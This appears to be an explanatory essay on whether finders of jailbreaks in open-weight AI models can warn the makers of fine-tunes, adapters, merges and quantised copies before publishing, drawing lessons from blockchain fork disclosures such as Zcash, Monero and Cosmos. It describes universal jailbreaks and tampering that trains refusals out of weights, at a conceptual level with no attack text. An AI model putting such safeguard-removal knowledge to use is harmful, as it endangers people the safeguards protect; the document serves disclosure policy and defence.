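# Telling the makers of open-weight derivatives about a jailbreak before the public: what carries over from blockchain forks

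## What jailbreaks, model derivatives, forks and coordinated disclosure are

Coordinated disclosure, a standard practice in software security, means privately telling the people who can fix a flaw about it, and publishing only once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. Blockchain developers, whose code other projects copy freely, commonly add that whoever finds a flaw in shared code should warn the projects that copied it before telling the public. Open-weight AI models also spread by copying, since anyone can download, alter and republish them. A characteristic flaw of these models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give what its safeguards should withhold.

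Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on nearly every kind of harmful request, in an open-weight model that thousands of people have built on. The company that trained the model can repair only its own next release. Other copies are on people's laptops, behind the chat services of firms the company has never dealt with, and inside models with different names. If the researcher tells only the company, everyone else stays exposed without knowing it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues point out in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that recipients of AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to contact each affected party. Publishing the jailbreak reaches all of them at once, but it also reaches anyone who wants to misuse the model. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, warns in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that the risk of helping attackers is especially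 significant when an attack transfers between models or hits open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally. Writing privately to everyone who built on the model avoids publication but still means telling thousands of strangers about a working attack.

### Open weights and what people make from them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer that term to "open-source" because many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code. The weights are what matter for disclosure, because anyone who has them can run and change the model without going through a company. A developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues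 (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the governance group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

A derivative is a model that someone makes from another model's weights. Sharing a design is not enough: under the definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, a model that reuses only another's architecture or code does not count. The original project is upstream of the projects that copied it, and they are downstream of it. Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open-weight models, distinguishes four kinds of derivative in its *Model Cards* documentation:

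- A fine-tune is the result of further training: someone takes the weights and trains them on new examples, such as medical questions or text in Swahili, which shifts some or all of the numbers.
- An adapter is a small add-on that someone trains while the original weights stay frozen. In the common method, LoRA, the add-on to a matrix of weights *W* is the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 16 wide, the add-on takes about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the nearly 17 million in *W*.
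- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest version by averaging them number by number. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of how to trace a model's ancestry, researchers mixed pairs of related models half and half, and also one quarter to three quarters.
- A quantised copy stores the same weights at lower precision, for instance by rounding each to one of 256 values, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages developers to upload such copies in separate repositories for users with limited computing power.

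Developers can apply these operations one after another. QLoRA, a method that *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reviews, trains an adapter on a base model already quantised to 4 bits. A derivative can therefore be several steps away from the model in which the researcher found the jailbreak, and a different person may be responsible for each step. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on recovering a model's lineage from its weights, reports that Hugging Face held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and that an earlier survey found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site.

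Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through a host. A host is a company that runs models for others and offers access through a website or a programming interface. It may serve the original model, a derivative, or both, and one large host can account for more use than thousands of rarely visited repositories.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also add filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Together, the refusal training and the filters are the model's safeguards. Only the effects of the refusal training are stored in the weights, so whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to use filters.

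Jailbreaks vary widely in scope. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. A narrow one works for a single prompt or a few. Counting universal jailbreaks requires a threshold, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) set at a success rate above 75% in at least one of the misuse domains tested. A jailbreak could meet that threshold and be useless outside one field. The researcher's dilemma is acute when a jailbreak is universal in the broader CNAS sense. A finder who reports a "universal" jailbreak should say in which domains it worked and how often.

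Tampering removes a model's safeguards by altering its weights. Someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, and Tse and colleagues warn that sharing a single altered version can give many people a model with compromised safeguards. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and works on a copy that somebody else runs, whereas an attacker who tampers with the weights has to run the altered model. Patching the original cannot prevent tampering, because the old weights remain in circulation.

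Jailbreaks can matter even when a model's weights are open. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, whereas using a known jailbreak on a hosted copy may take little more than typing. But keeping a jailbreak secret protects very little against an attacker who has the weights and the means to retrain them.

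Developers of closed models keep far more control over them. In June 2026, after reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. The severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute at the time, according to CNAS. Whether or not the shutdown was proportionate, one company could carry it out, whereas no one can shut off access to weights that others have already downloaded.

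### Forks

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in agreement by running software with the same rules. "Fork" has two senses here. Developers can fork the code by copying an existing blockchain's software, changing what they like, and starting a new ledger. The new project inherits the old one's bugs but not its transaction history. A chain can also fork when part of the network adopts rules that the rest reject, which produces two ledgers with the same history up to that point. Bitcoin Cash began this way. Fields explains in *Responsible disclosure in the era of cryptocurrencies* that it derives from Bitcoin but is distinct from it and incompatible with it.

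For the purpose of warning people the two senses come to much the same thing, because the projects on both sides of a split usually run largely the same code. A fork, then, is a blockchain project that began as a copy of another's code, with or without its transaction history. (Developers also use the word for a change of rules that a whole network adopts together. That creates no new project, and so nobody extra to warn.)

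A model derivative resembles a fork, but a fork copies source code, whereas a derivative copies weights. A programmer who knows about a flaw in source code can search for the faulty lines and replace them, but a jailbreak can't be fixed this way because weights have no such lines.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Much of the written guidance on disclosure comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC presents coordinated disclosure as a middle course between publishing everything immediately and never telling anyone, and cites earlier Carnegie Mellon research that found neither extreme best for society. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces the process to two questions, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?", which the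 finder keeps asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

In the ordinary case of one finder and one software maker, the steps that CERT/CC sets out in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* amount to this:

1. Report. The finder describes the flaw to the maker of the software, or to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to everyone affected and manages the timing.
2. Confirm. The maker checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
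3. Fix. The maker prepares and tests a patch or, failing that, a workaround.
4. Embargo. From the report until an agreed date, those who know about the flaw keep it secret. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days unless the parties settle on another timeline.
5. Publish. The maker, the finder or the coordinator issues a public advisory, and users install the fix.

The embargo overlaps with confirming and fixing the flaw. In *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC describes it as a courtesy to the maker unless there is a binding agreement, and treats it as over once the flaw becomes public or attackers start using it. Users install the fix after publication, so publication starts a race between users who update and attackers who read the advisory. Some makers try to get ahead with a silent patch, a fix they release without saying that it closes a security flaw.

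More parties make almost every step of coordinated disclosure harder. CERT/CC concedes in *Multiparty CVD* that a coordinator is nearly certain either to miss a downstream maker or to leave some makers waiting with finished fixes while others catch up. When many products contain the same faulty component, its maker writes the fix and everyone downstream has to build it in. Each extra link in that chain lowers the chance that the fix arrives in time, or at all. Coordination is harder still when several makers have the same flaw in separate products, because each must write its own repair. A fine-tune may also need its own repair because, although derivatives share a base model much as products share a component, a fine-tune contains no untouched copy of the base for its maker to swap out.

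Timing also gets harder. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, warns in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that one maker's published fix can reveal the same flaw in other makers' products. The fixes should therefore come out together, so more people have to keep the secret for longer. In *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, CERT/CC calculates the risk of a leak. If each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.999 raised to the number of parties, which is about 99% for ten parties, 90% for a hundred and 37% for a thousand. Real parties won't leak independently or with equal probability, as this calculation assumes, but a thousand parties is a realistic number. For the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, CERT/CC notified 1,643 makers and was fairly sure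 that it had missed some.

When many users depend on downstream makers whom nobody can identify, CERT/CC advises shortening the embargo and relying more on publication, partly because those makers become known through it.

### The norm and its four premises

The blockchain norm in its simplest form is: notify every fork before publishing. Projects have written versions of it into policy. Bitcoin ABC's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from a developer of Bitcoin Cash software, commits the project to passing on what it learns to neighbouring projects that a flaw could affect. The case for the norm is easy to see. A fork probably runs the same faulty code, its users have money at stake, and the first public patch shows attackers where to look. But the case depends on four premises:

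1. The finder can list and reach the affected parties.
2. They share the flaw.
3. The private interval protects someone.
4. Telling them does not leak it.

For open-weight models, each premise needs its own evidence. Listing and reaching are measured by coverage, the share of actual use, not of model files, that a notification reaches. A message to one busy host may achieve more coverage than messages to a thousand hobbyists. A derivative may share the flaw only partly. Its inheritance rate is the percentage of attack inputs effective against the base model that also work on the derivative. If 100 inputs work on the base and 60 of those work on a fine-tune, the rate is 60%. The interval before publication protects someone only if a recipient can do something useful in that time, such as adding a filter, and if attackers don't already have the jailbreak or an equally easy substitute. Leakage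 depends on how many people hear about the jailbreak, how much each of them learns, and whether a visible repair reveals the rest.

Weaknesses in the first three premises compound. If a notice reaches the parties behind half of all use, half of that use is on copies that share the flaw, and half of those copies have someone who can act in time, then the notice protects an eighth of all use, assuming the shares are independent. A leak could expose every copy that shares the flaw, including those whose makers never got the notice.

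## How blockchain projects notify forks, and where that has failed

In 2020, six researchers, some of whom had reported cryptocurrency flaws themselves, reviewed past disclosures and sorted their advice into dos, don'ts and things that depend on the case. Their advice on warning forks, "Notify all affected projects unless there is conflict", went under "depends", as did the use of white lies. The dos included publishing a contact address and an encryption key, and keeping in touch with competitors who share code.

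Conflict is common because forks and their upstream projects often compete for the same investors, sometimes with only small technical differences between them. Anyone who learns of a flaw can exploit it for money quickly and anonymously, so a project's maintainers could use a warning to attack a competitor, or even their own users. Repairs are also slow. Many flaws are in the rules by which a network's computers accept or reject transactions. Changing those rules is safe only if a large majority of the computers adopt the change together, and no developer can force them to do so. The flaw therefore has to stay secret while dozens of independent operators prepare, some of whom could profit by breaking that secrecy.

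### Can a neglected fork hold up publication?

In September 2017, Simon Liu asked on bitcoin-dev, the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, whether Bitcoin had fixed flaws without announcing them, since the public list of its vulnerabilities had gained only one entry in almost three years. Matt Corallo replied that a number of altcoins (cryptocurrencies other than Bitcoin) were still running old, unpatched forks of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, and that this made it hard to disclose anything without putting people at risk.

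Towns (2017), in *Responsible disclosure of bugs*, answered with a timetable. It counts from the day the developers have a fix or a workaround:

- Day 1: they tell a small trusted group, such as altcoin maintainers, exchanges and perhaps wallet developers.
- About day 7: the patch may enter the public code, with no mention of a vulnerability.
- Day 90: a test version containing the fix comes out.
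- Day 120: the official release follows.
- Day 134: the developers publish the details.

Altcoin maintainers would therefore get more than four months' warning, after which publication would go ahead whether or not they had patched. Towns thought silence gave everyone a false sense of security and encouraged people to neglect their updates. That seems right for maintainers. If publication has to wait until every fork has patched, a fork that never updates can block it forever, and everyone else keeps using software whose security record looks better than it is. But when attackers exploit an abandoned fork, the people who lose money are mostly its users, who may not know that their coin runs on old code.

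The timetable's weakness is that the patch is public for about 127 days before anyone publicly explains it. Towns wanted to vary the private descriptions automatically so that a leaker could be identified, but that wouldn't stop an outsider from reading the code and working out what the change is for.

### Zcash and the fork it left out

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide the amounts and parties in a transaction, and several projects have copied its code. On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind it, found a mistake in a cryptography paper that Zcash and several other coins relied on. An attacker could have used the mistake to create unlimited counterfeit coins without anyone noticing (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*).

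Four people at the company kept the secret for almost eight months. They hid the fix in a scheduled upgrade on 28 October, removed the dangerous data from their websites, and falsely said they had lost it. On 13 November they told Komodo and Horizen, two forks that had mutual disclosure agreements with Zcash, and set a 90-day limit. They published on 5 February 2019, 100 days after protecting their own users and 84 days after telling the forks.

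The norm worked as intended for these two forks. Horizen had finished its upgrade by 18 January. CERT/CC's default 45-day embargo would have ended on 28 December, three weeks too early, though Horizen might have upgraded faster if it had been given less time.

The company behind Zcash did not tell Bitcoin Private about the flaw. Bitcoin Private descended from Zcash through ZClassic, a fork whose founders had removed the payout that funded the company, and it still appeared vulnerable when the news came out. Sean Bowe, a Zcash researcher, told Hackett that there had been no responsible way to disclose the flaw to Bitcoin Private's team, citing evidence that someone involved in the project had secretly created coins at its launch. Zooko Wilcox, the company's chief executive, said the company did not want to tell more parties until most of the exposed market value was safe.

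Wilcox's reason explains why the forks had to wait for Zcash's own fix, but not why one of them was still waiting in February. On the values Hackett gives for February 2019, Zcash was worth $150 million, Komodo $72 million, Horizen $22 million and Bitcoin Private $18 million. Zcash made up more than half of that total, so by these figures most of the exposed value was safe from 28 October onward. Bowe's distrust explains the later delay, and it was reasonable, since a warning would have given a team with an unexplained secret mint the means to print Zcash-style coins on any network that had not yet patched. The three patched projects made up 93% of the four projects' combined value, which is very good coverage, but publication left Bitcoin Private's holders, who had the other 7% and had done nothing wrong, open to attack by anyone.

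Zcash's institutions have since put this selectivity in writing. The Zcash Foundation lists the neighbouring projects with which it has bilateral agreements, and it promises other projects only its best effort when a flaw has never affected Zcash itself. According to ZecHub, a community-run guide, the Foundation and the Electric Coin Company both depart from the shared disclosure standard when a bug would allow counterfeiting, because an attacker could exploit it on a private ledger without anyone being able to tell who did it or where.

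### Most copies were not live networks

A few months before Gabizon's discovery, a group of researchers had faced the problem of having many projects to notify. They had reported a flaw in Zcoin, another privacy coin, which then hired one of them to help fix it. That work uncovered two more flaws, one that let an attacker create coins and another that let an attacker steal them in transit. Both were in libzerocoin, a prototype library that Zcoin had used unchanged, even though it came with a prominent warning that it surely contained mistakes.

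More than 1,600 public code repositories contained exact copies of libzerocoin, and the researchers concluded that they could not tell that many people in confidence. But most of the copies were not in use. The researchers found fewer than ten actual cryptocurrencies and trusted four of them enough to disclose the flaw. None had a clear contact point or a procedure for handling a report.

Shortening the list made notification possible, but it did not get the projects to cooperate. The first project the researchers told refused to say which of its competitors had the same flaw. The projects also released their patches at different times, and the first patch showed attackers what to look for in the projects that had not yet patched. Attackers stole from one currency this way. They also attacked Zcoin, where the new version had not spread fast enough.

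Zcoin found another coin-creation bug in April 2019, and this time it warned three competitors and switched off the affected feature. It took ten days to find the cause, which was in the protocol's design rather than its code. Zcoin therefore had to move to a different protocol, and the affected funds stayed frozen until July. The useful response for the competitors was to switch the feature off too. PIVX, a currency built on the same protocol, already had a control for that.

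### Monero's warning and the Bytecoin theft

Monero's case casts the most doubt on the premise that telling people about a flaw does not leak it. In February 2017 a post on a cryptography mailing list implied that anyone could create coins in Monero and in every other currency built on the same protocol, CryptoNote. Monero's developers wrote a patch within three days, disguised its purpose, and gave it privately to exchanges and mining pools (groups that combine their computers to add blocks to the ledger). In April the whole Monero network adopted new rules that closed the hole. The developers wrote privately to the teams behind the other CryptoNote coins only after that.

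Immediately afterwards, someone used the flaw to create 693 million coins on one of them, Bytecoin. Nobody has established who did it. The timing suggests a recipient of the warning, or someone a recipient told. But the original post had been public for about two months, and anyone could compare Monero's new code with the old, so an outsider could have found the flaw without the warning. We can't tell from this case how often warnings leak, but it shows how little time a recipient may have once the upstream project has changed its own rules.

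Fifteen days later, Monero's developers published an account that named the competitors still unpatched, including Bytecoin. (The 2020 review advised against singling out vulnerable competitors.) Investors then bid Bytecoin's price up fivefold, which benefited whoever held the new coins. Bytecoin was briefly among the ten most valuable cryptocurrencies.

### Reaching a large fork, and misleading all of them

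Even a valuable fork could be hard to notify. In April 2018 Fields, who works on Bitcoin Core, was reading recent changes to the main Bitcoin Cash software and found a flaw that could have split that network in two. Finding the flaw took less than ten minutes, but reporting it took days. Bitcoin Cash was among the world's most valuable cryptocurrencies, yet its developers had published no disclosure policy and no encryption keys. With billions of dollars at stake, Fields also wanted to stay anonymous, because a signed report would look like proof of guilt if somebody else exploited the flaw in the meantime.

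Fields took about five hours to get a key through a throwaway account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, which flagged the account soon afterwards. Fields received no reply to the report, but about 48 hours after sending it saw a disguised fix appear in the public code and concluded that someone had read the report. The developers had fixed the flaw by 7 May, when the case became public. Fields did not think forks could count on this sort of help, since developers have enough to do keeping up with one project.

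A few months later a Bitcoin Cash developer in turn anonymously reported a flaw to Bitcoin and several other projects. The code had lacked a necessary check for almost two years, since before the two currencies separated, and many forks had inherited the flaw. An attacker could use it to crash other people's machines or to create coins out of nothing. Bitcoin's developers spoke first to the miners who controlled most of the network's computing power, then announced a patch for the crash. They told nobody about the more serious problem, the creation of coins, until the network had upgraded.

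This was a lie of omission to every fork, and it seems to have worked. The lesser bug was bad enough to make people upgrade, and its patch fixed both. Nobody exploited the flaw on Bitcoin, and the forks got time to copy the fix, though some people complained about the sudden release. Bitcoin's developers had taken a slower approach in 2014, when they tightened a rule about digital signatures through a series of small, dull-looking changes and kept silent until more than 95% of miners had upgraded, about ten months later. In both cases, forks that promptly copied upstream changes were safe without being told anything, but the rest had no reason to think they should copy them.

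### Cosmos, where silence failed

Cosmos Labs maintains software that more than a hundred public blockchains use. One part of it, Cosmos EVM, lets those chains run applications written for Ethereum. In August 2026, thieves used a flaw in Cosmos EVM to drain six of the chains.

Cosmos Labs' policy at the time, the *Bug Bounty Program*, gave the company two procedures. For most vulnerabilities, it would silently include the patch in an ordinary public release and explain the flaw later. The explanation came after about four weeks for lesser flaws, and after the affected version had reached the end of its life for serious ones. In emergencies, the company would give the fix privately to key operators before any public disclosure. For an immediate or network-wide risk, the company promised private distribution, other emergency measures, or a coordinated upgrade.

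In January 2026 Cosmos Labs had handled another Cosmos EVM flaw by contacting chains directly. It learned of the flaw on 21 January from suspicious activity on a chain called Saga, which lost roughly $7 million according to Rekt's *Mantra* (2026), an article from an outlet whose writers are anonymous. GitLab's *GHSA-54gx-3cgr-7mfm* (2026) records that the company then contacted the chains it knew were running the affected component and helped them where necessary. The public explanation did not come until March. By then every affected chain the company knew of had upgraded or put protections in place, according to the advisory reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26933* (2026).

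The August flaw went the other way. A researcher reported it through the bug bounty programme on 25 April. Cosmos Labs' testers could not reproduce the attack on chains that count their tokens to 18 decimal places, as live ones did, and concluded that no real money was at risk. Later events, in Universal Time, come from The Hacker News (2026), The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026) and Rekt:

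| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May | The fix enters the public development code without an advisory |
| 27 July | An independent researcher publishes a write-up of the underlying attack |
| 13 August | Cosmos Labs has confirmed that the flaw affects every Cosmos EVM chain |
| 19 August, 23:01 | Releases with the fix come out, described as containing "important security fixes" |
| 20 August, 07:16 | A developer at Push Chain, a fork, publicly describes the flaw and how to exploit it |
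| 20 August, 19:06 | The first theft begins, on MANTRA Chain |
| 21 August, 03:36 | Cosmos Labs sends its first private notice to chains |
| 22 August | Thieves drain TAC and KiiChain |

By 25 August the thieves had sold stolen tokens for about $5.7 million.

The April misjudgement started the trouble, but by 13 August, a week before the first theft, Cosmos Labs knew that every chain was vulnerable. In the post-mortem that The Hacker News quotes, the company explained that it would normally have sent such a patch out privately, but this one had been public since May and nobody seemed to have exploited it. By then, the lack of known attacks was weak evidence of safety, because several outsiders had found the flaw independently, one had written about it, and the new releases were about to draw attention to it.

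Chains then had twenty hours to update. MANTRA's 38 validators, the independent operators who confirm its transactions, all had to adopt the new version together. In its post-mortem, which The Block quotes, MANTRA called that timeframe unrealistic, particularly without an advisory explaining the urgency.

 

KiiChain complained that the chains should have been told to halt. A patch takes days to review and roll out, it said, but a chain can stop producing blocks in minutes, which would have protected the funds. According to Rekt, the first private notice recommended upgrading and did not mention halting. The Block dates the advice to halt to 22 August, after the thieves had hit all three named chains. The Defiant's *Cosmos Labs Urges EVM Chains To Halt* puts it six days after the patch, which would be 25 August. Perhaps the earlier advice was private and the later advice public.

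Cosmos Labs called the Push Chain developer's post "highly unusual". The developer credited the finding to an outside audit and wrote that no released version contained the fix, apparently unaware of the releases eight hours earlier. An embargo can't bind people who don't know about it. It is unclear how much harm the post did, because the thief's wallet had received its funds almost four hours before it appeared. MANTRA reported the timing but declined to draw a conclusion from it.

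The private notices helped once they went out. Cosmos Labs coordinated with 40 chains and worked with 13 others to patch or halt before anyone attacked them. But it had no complete list of who used its software, and during the response it discovered 11 Cosmos EVM deployments it had never heard of.

Some forks could not just copy the repair either. A ZetaChain contributor found that the upstream patch left ZetaChain's fork open to attack, because the fork ran a duplicate of the faulty function and the patch changed only the original. Such a fork could pass every test while its live code stayed vulnerable. The Hacker News reports that Warden Protocol took the simpler step of blocking users from creating the type of account the attack needed.

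By October Cosmos Labs had replaced its policy. Every fix, whatever its severity, now goes first into new private repositories that the company creates each month. Development teams and major exchanges get access if they have passed an identity check and run the software in production. They see the full explanation of each flaw and decide what to do. A critical fix stays private for at least ten days, and then everything becomes public at the start of the next month. Teams may give their operators a compiled program containing the fix but not the fix's source code, and a team that shares the source code loses access.

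Ten days is much better than twenty hours, but the new policy gives every vetted team full details of every flaw, so it relies heavily on the vetting. It also doesn't help deployments that never register.

### Did Zcash warn the forks in June 2026?

Zcash faced the question of notifying other projects again this year, after security researcher Taylor Hornby found a flaw on 29 May in Orchard, the newest part of its system for private transactions. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the flaw had allowed unlimited, undetectable counterfeiting within Orchard since May 2022. They think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw before Hornby found it, but they cannot rule it out. Other projects had also deployed Orchard.

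*Coordinated Zcash Network Upgrade Underway* (2026), the Zcash developers' announcement of the emergency, says they were "also notifying the maintainers of other protocols that have deployed Orchard". Their later account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, confirms that they shared information with those maintainers. Neither statement names the projects or dates the warnings. Miners and exchanges began hearing privately on the evening of 31 May, about a day before the first emergency change took effect. The announcement's wording suggests that the maintainers of the other protocols heard at about the same time as the public, though some may have heard sooner.

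The order of the repair may have helped them. The developers first switched Orchard off, because anyone reading the code of a direct patch could have seen what was wrong. They brought it back with the real fix on 3 June. For about a day, outsiders knew only that Orchard had a problem, but even that was a useful hint. Hornby, searching with Anthropic's AI model Opus 4.8, had found the flaw one day after the model's release, and a capable attacker who knew where to look might not have needed much longer. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the advisory listing the shared libraries that downstream projects should upgrade, appeared on 6 July, more than a month after the fix.

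So the forks got a warning, but whether they got time to use it is unknown.

### Where the norm worked

The cleanest recent success involved a handful of operators on a single network. On 4 April 2026, a researcher reported several Zcash flaws, including one that could crash the network's computers. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (Jayu, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers finished patches by 10 April and gave them privately to the big mining pools. F2Pool installed its patch the next day, Luxor and Foundry had confirmed theirs by the 16th, and ViaBTC confirmed on the 17th, when the public release came out. By then, pools with a large majority of the network's computing power were running the fix. These pools were operators of Zcash, not forks of it, but the successful warnings to forks worked in partly the same way.

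There were few live networks to reach, only Komodo and Horizen in one case. Even libzerocoin, which had 1,600 copies, was used by fewer than ten live currencies. A finder can phone that many people, check who they are and leave out any who seem dishonest. But Cosmos had over a hundred chains and no full list, so nobody could warn the people who weren't registered.

The operators also had money at stake, which is why a mining pool will install an unexplained patch overnight. That stake also gives them a reason to abuse what they know. The price of Zcash fell 31% in a day after the Orchard disclosure, according to Unchained, so anyone with advance notice could have profited by selling early, without exploiting the flaw.

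When a patch existed, forks had something definite to install and could test whether it worked. MANTRA ran a working copy of the attack against the patched software and confirmed that the attack failed. ZetaChain's trouble shows why a fork has to run this test on its own code. When no patch existed, as with Zcoin in 2019, a warning was useful only because the project could switch off the dangerous feature.

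Last, a blockchain can set when its new rules begin, usually by naming a future block, and publication can wait until they take effect. Separate projects don't automatically have a shared start time. The security firm Dedaub helped with a rescue after attackers had planted hidden control in dozens of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The contracts belonged to many different projects, and the rescuers spent 36 hours assessing the threat and looking for people to contact, according to Dedaub's *CPIMP Attack*. They could not repair all the contracts in one step, and any single repair might have alerted the attackers and led them to empty the rest.

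## Can the makers of derivatives be listed and reached?

Dedaub's rescuers had dozens of contracts to trace. A researcher who wanted to warn everyone who has built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, would have more than 170,000 derivatives to trace on Hugging Face alone. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports that figure in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), its summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

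In August there were 151,448 Qwen derivatives, and the number had grown by 180 to 210 a day since January, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. At that rate, 8,100 to 9,450 more would appear during CERT/CC's default 45-day embargo, so a list that was complete on the first day would be missing thousands of derivatives by the last.

Google's models, which include the open-weight Gemma family, came second in August with 82,506 derivatives. The same report put Qwen's total at 4.7 times that of Meta's Llama, so Llama had about 32,000. DeepSeek had about 6,000 in mid-2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, and presumably has more now. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives downloads instead of derivatives for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at over 3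 million a month.

The totals depend heavily on who is counting. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure at the time. Some of the difference may be models on ModelScope, Alibaba's distribution platform. Including every model with a Qwen tag also raises the total, from 113,000 to over 200,000 in an earlier count by Hugging Face (2026).

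A family total also overstates the work for any one jailbreak, because Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models and the flaw may be in only one of them. The finder needs that model's own family tree. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced one for IBM's Granite 3.1. The tree had 146 derivatives over several generations, but only 18 came directly from IBM's model: five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. All the later generations descended from two of the fine-tunes. A finder who wrote only to the makers of those 18 would cover 12% of the tree.

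### How descent goes on record

People who upload a fine-tune to Hugging Face can name its base model in the page's metadata. The page then carries a tag that begins `base_model:finetune:` and ends with the base model's name. Adapters have a similar tag. Anyone can collect these tags and draw a family tree of models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links between parents and children.

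But uploaders fill in the metadata themselves, and many leave fields blank. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, contrast this with ordinary software, where package managers automatically record which components a program uses. They found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation on Hugging Face were empty. The 60% figure in the survey that modelDNA cites overstates the missing records, because some models without a documented parent were trained from scratch and never had one.

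Even when a tag is present, it may not help others identify the parent model. One list of models on Hugging Face, from August 2026, includes an adapter whose recorded parent is a cache folder, presumably on the machine that trained it, so nobody else can look it up.

The model card, a model's documentation page, sometimes has the missing information. About 67% of the models in Laufer and colleagues' data had one. But a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, annotators looked for each model's parent by hand in its card, its repository and any accompanying paper, which is feasible for the most important models but hardly for 170,000.

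Developers might be able to use their licences to make people keep better records, but there is some reason to doubt it. Laufer and colleagues looked at 320,065 cases in which a derivative could have kept its parent's licence, and in about 15% of them it had a different one. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones, and some apparently breached the original terms. People who drop the terms they inherit probably won't register a contact address because a licence tells them to.

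### Working out a missing parent

The files that come with a model contain some evidence of its descent. Most language models on Hugging Face need a configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers on the names of these settings and the repository's tags, using a dataset of 317,133 language models. The classifiers identified the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the kind of task 91.3% of the time. They also labelled every model, whereas older methods, which copy labels from a model's neighbours in the family tree, left between 7.5% and 16.6% unlabelled. Filling in the missing labels raised the number of derivation histories the researchers could follow from 31,795 to 131,788.

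These classifiers identify what kind of model something is and how its maker derived it, but not which model it came from, so someone trying to notify people can narrow the search to a family at best. Occasionally the configuration file names the original model. The file for a model called rockchatbot, which the researchers reproduce, still has the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small in its first line.

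Other methods, including modelDNA, compare the models themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a child tends to stay closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. A model's answers can also carry traces of its ancestry. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) used 50 prompts from each of six datasets and collected five answers to each prompt to capture what Llama and Qwen variants knew. If every model answers every prompt, that comes to 1,500 answers per model, or 255 million for all the Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

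The trials have covered far fewer models than the real problem involves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) used five trees of seven to nine models each, which the researchers made themselves by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on tasks such as summarising and translating. Success on a tree of nine would be weak evidence that a method works on a tree with thousands of nearly identical siblings. All of these methods also need a model to examine. A finder can use them to identify a suspicious-looking model on the Hub as a Qwen derivative, but not to discover a copy on a company's own servers that nobody outside knows about.

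### Who is at the other end

Public derivatives with an active maker are the simplest case, but there are far fewer of them than there are derivatives in total. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts a derivative as meaningful only if it has more than five downloads. Some makers are also especially well placed to pass on a warning. Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantised and ready-to-tune form, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August report, after Alibaba and Google. Many derivatives are therefore built from an intermediary's copy of the original model, and the intermediary may know more about the people downstream than the original developer does.

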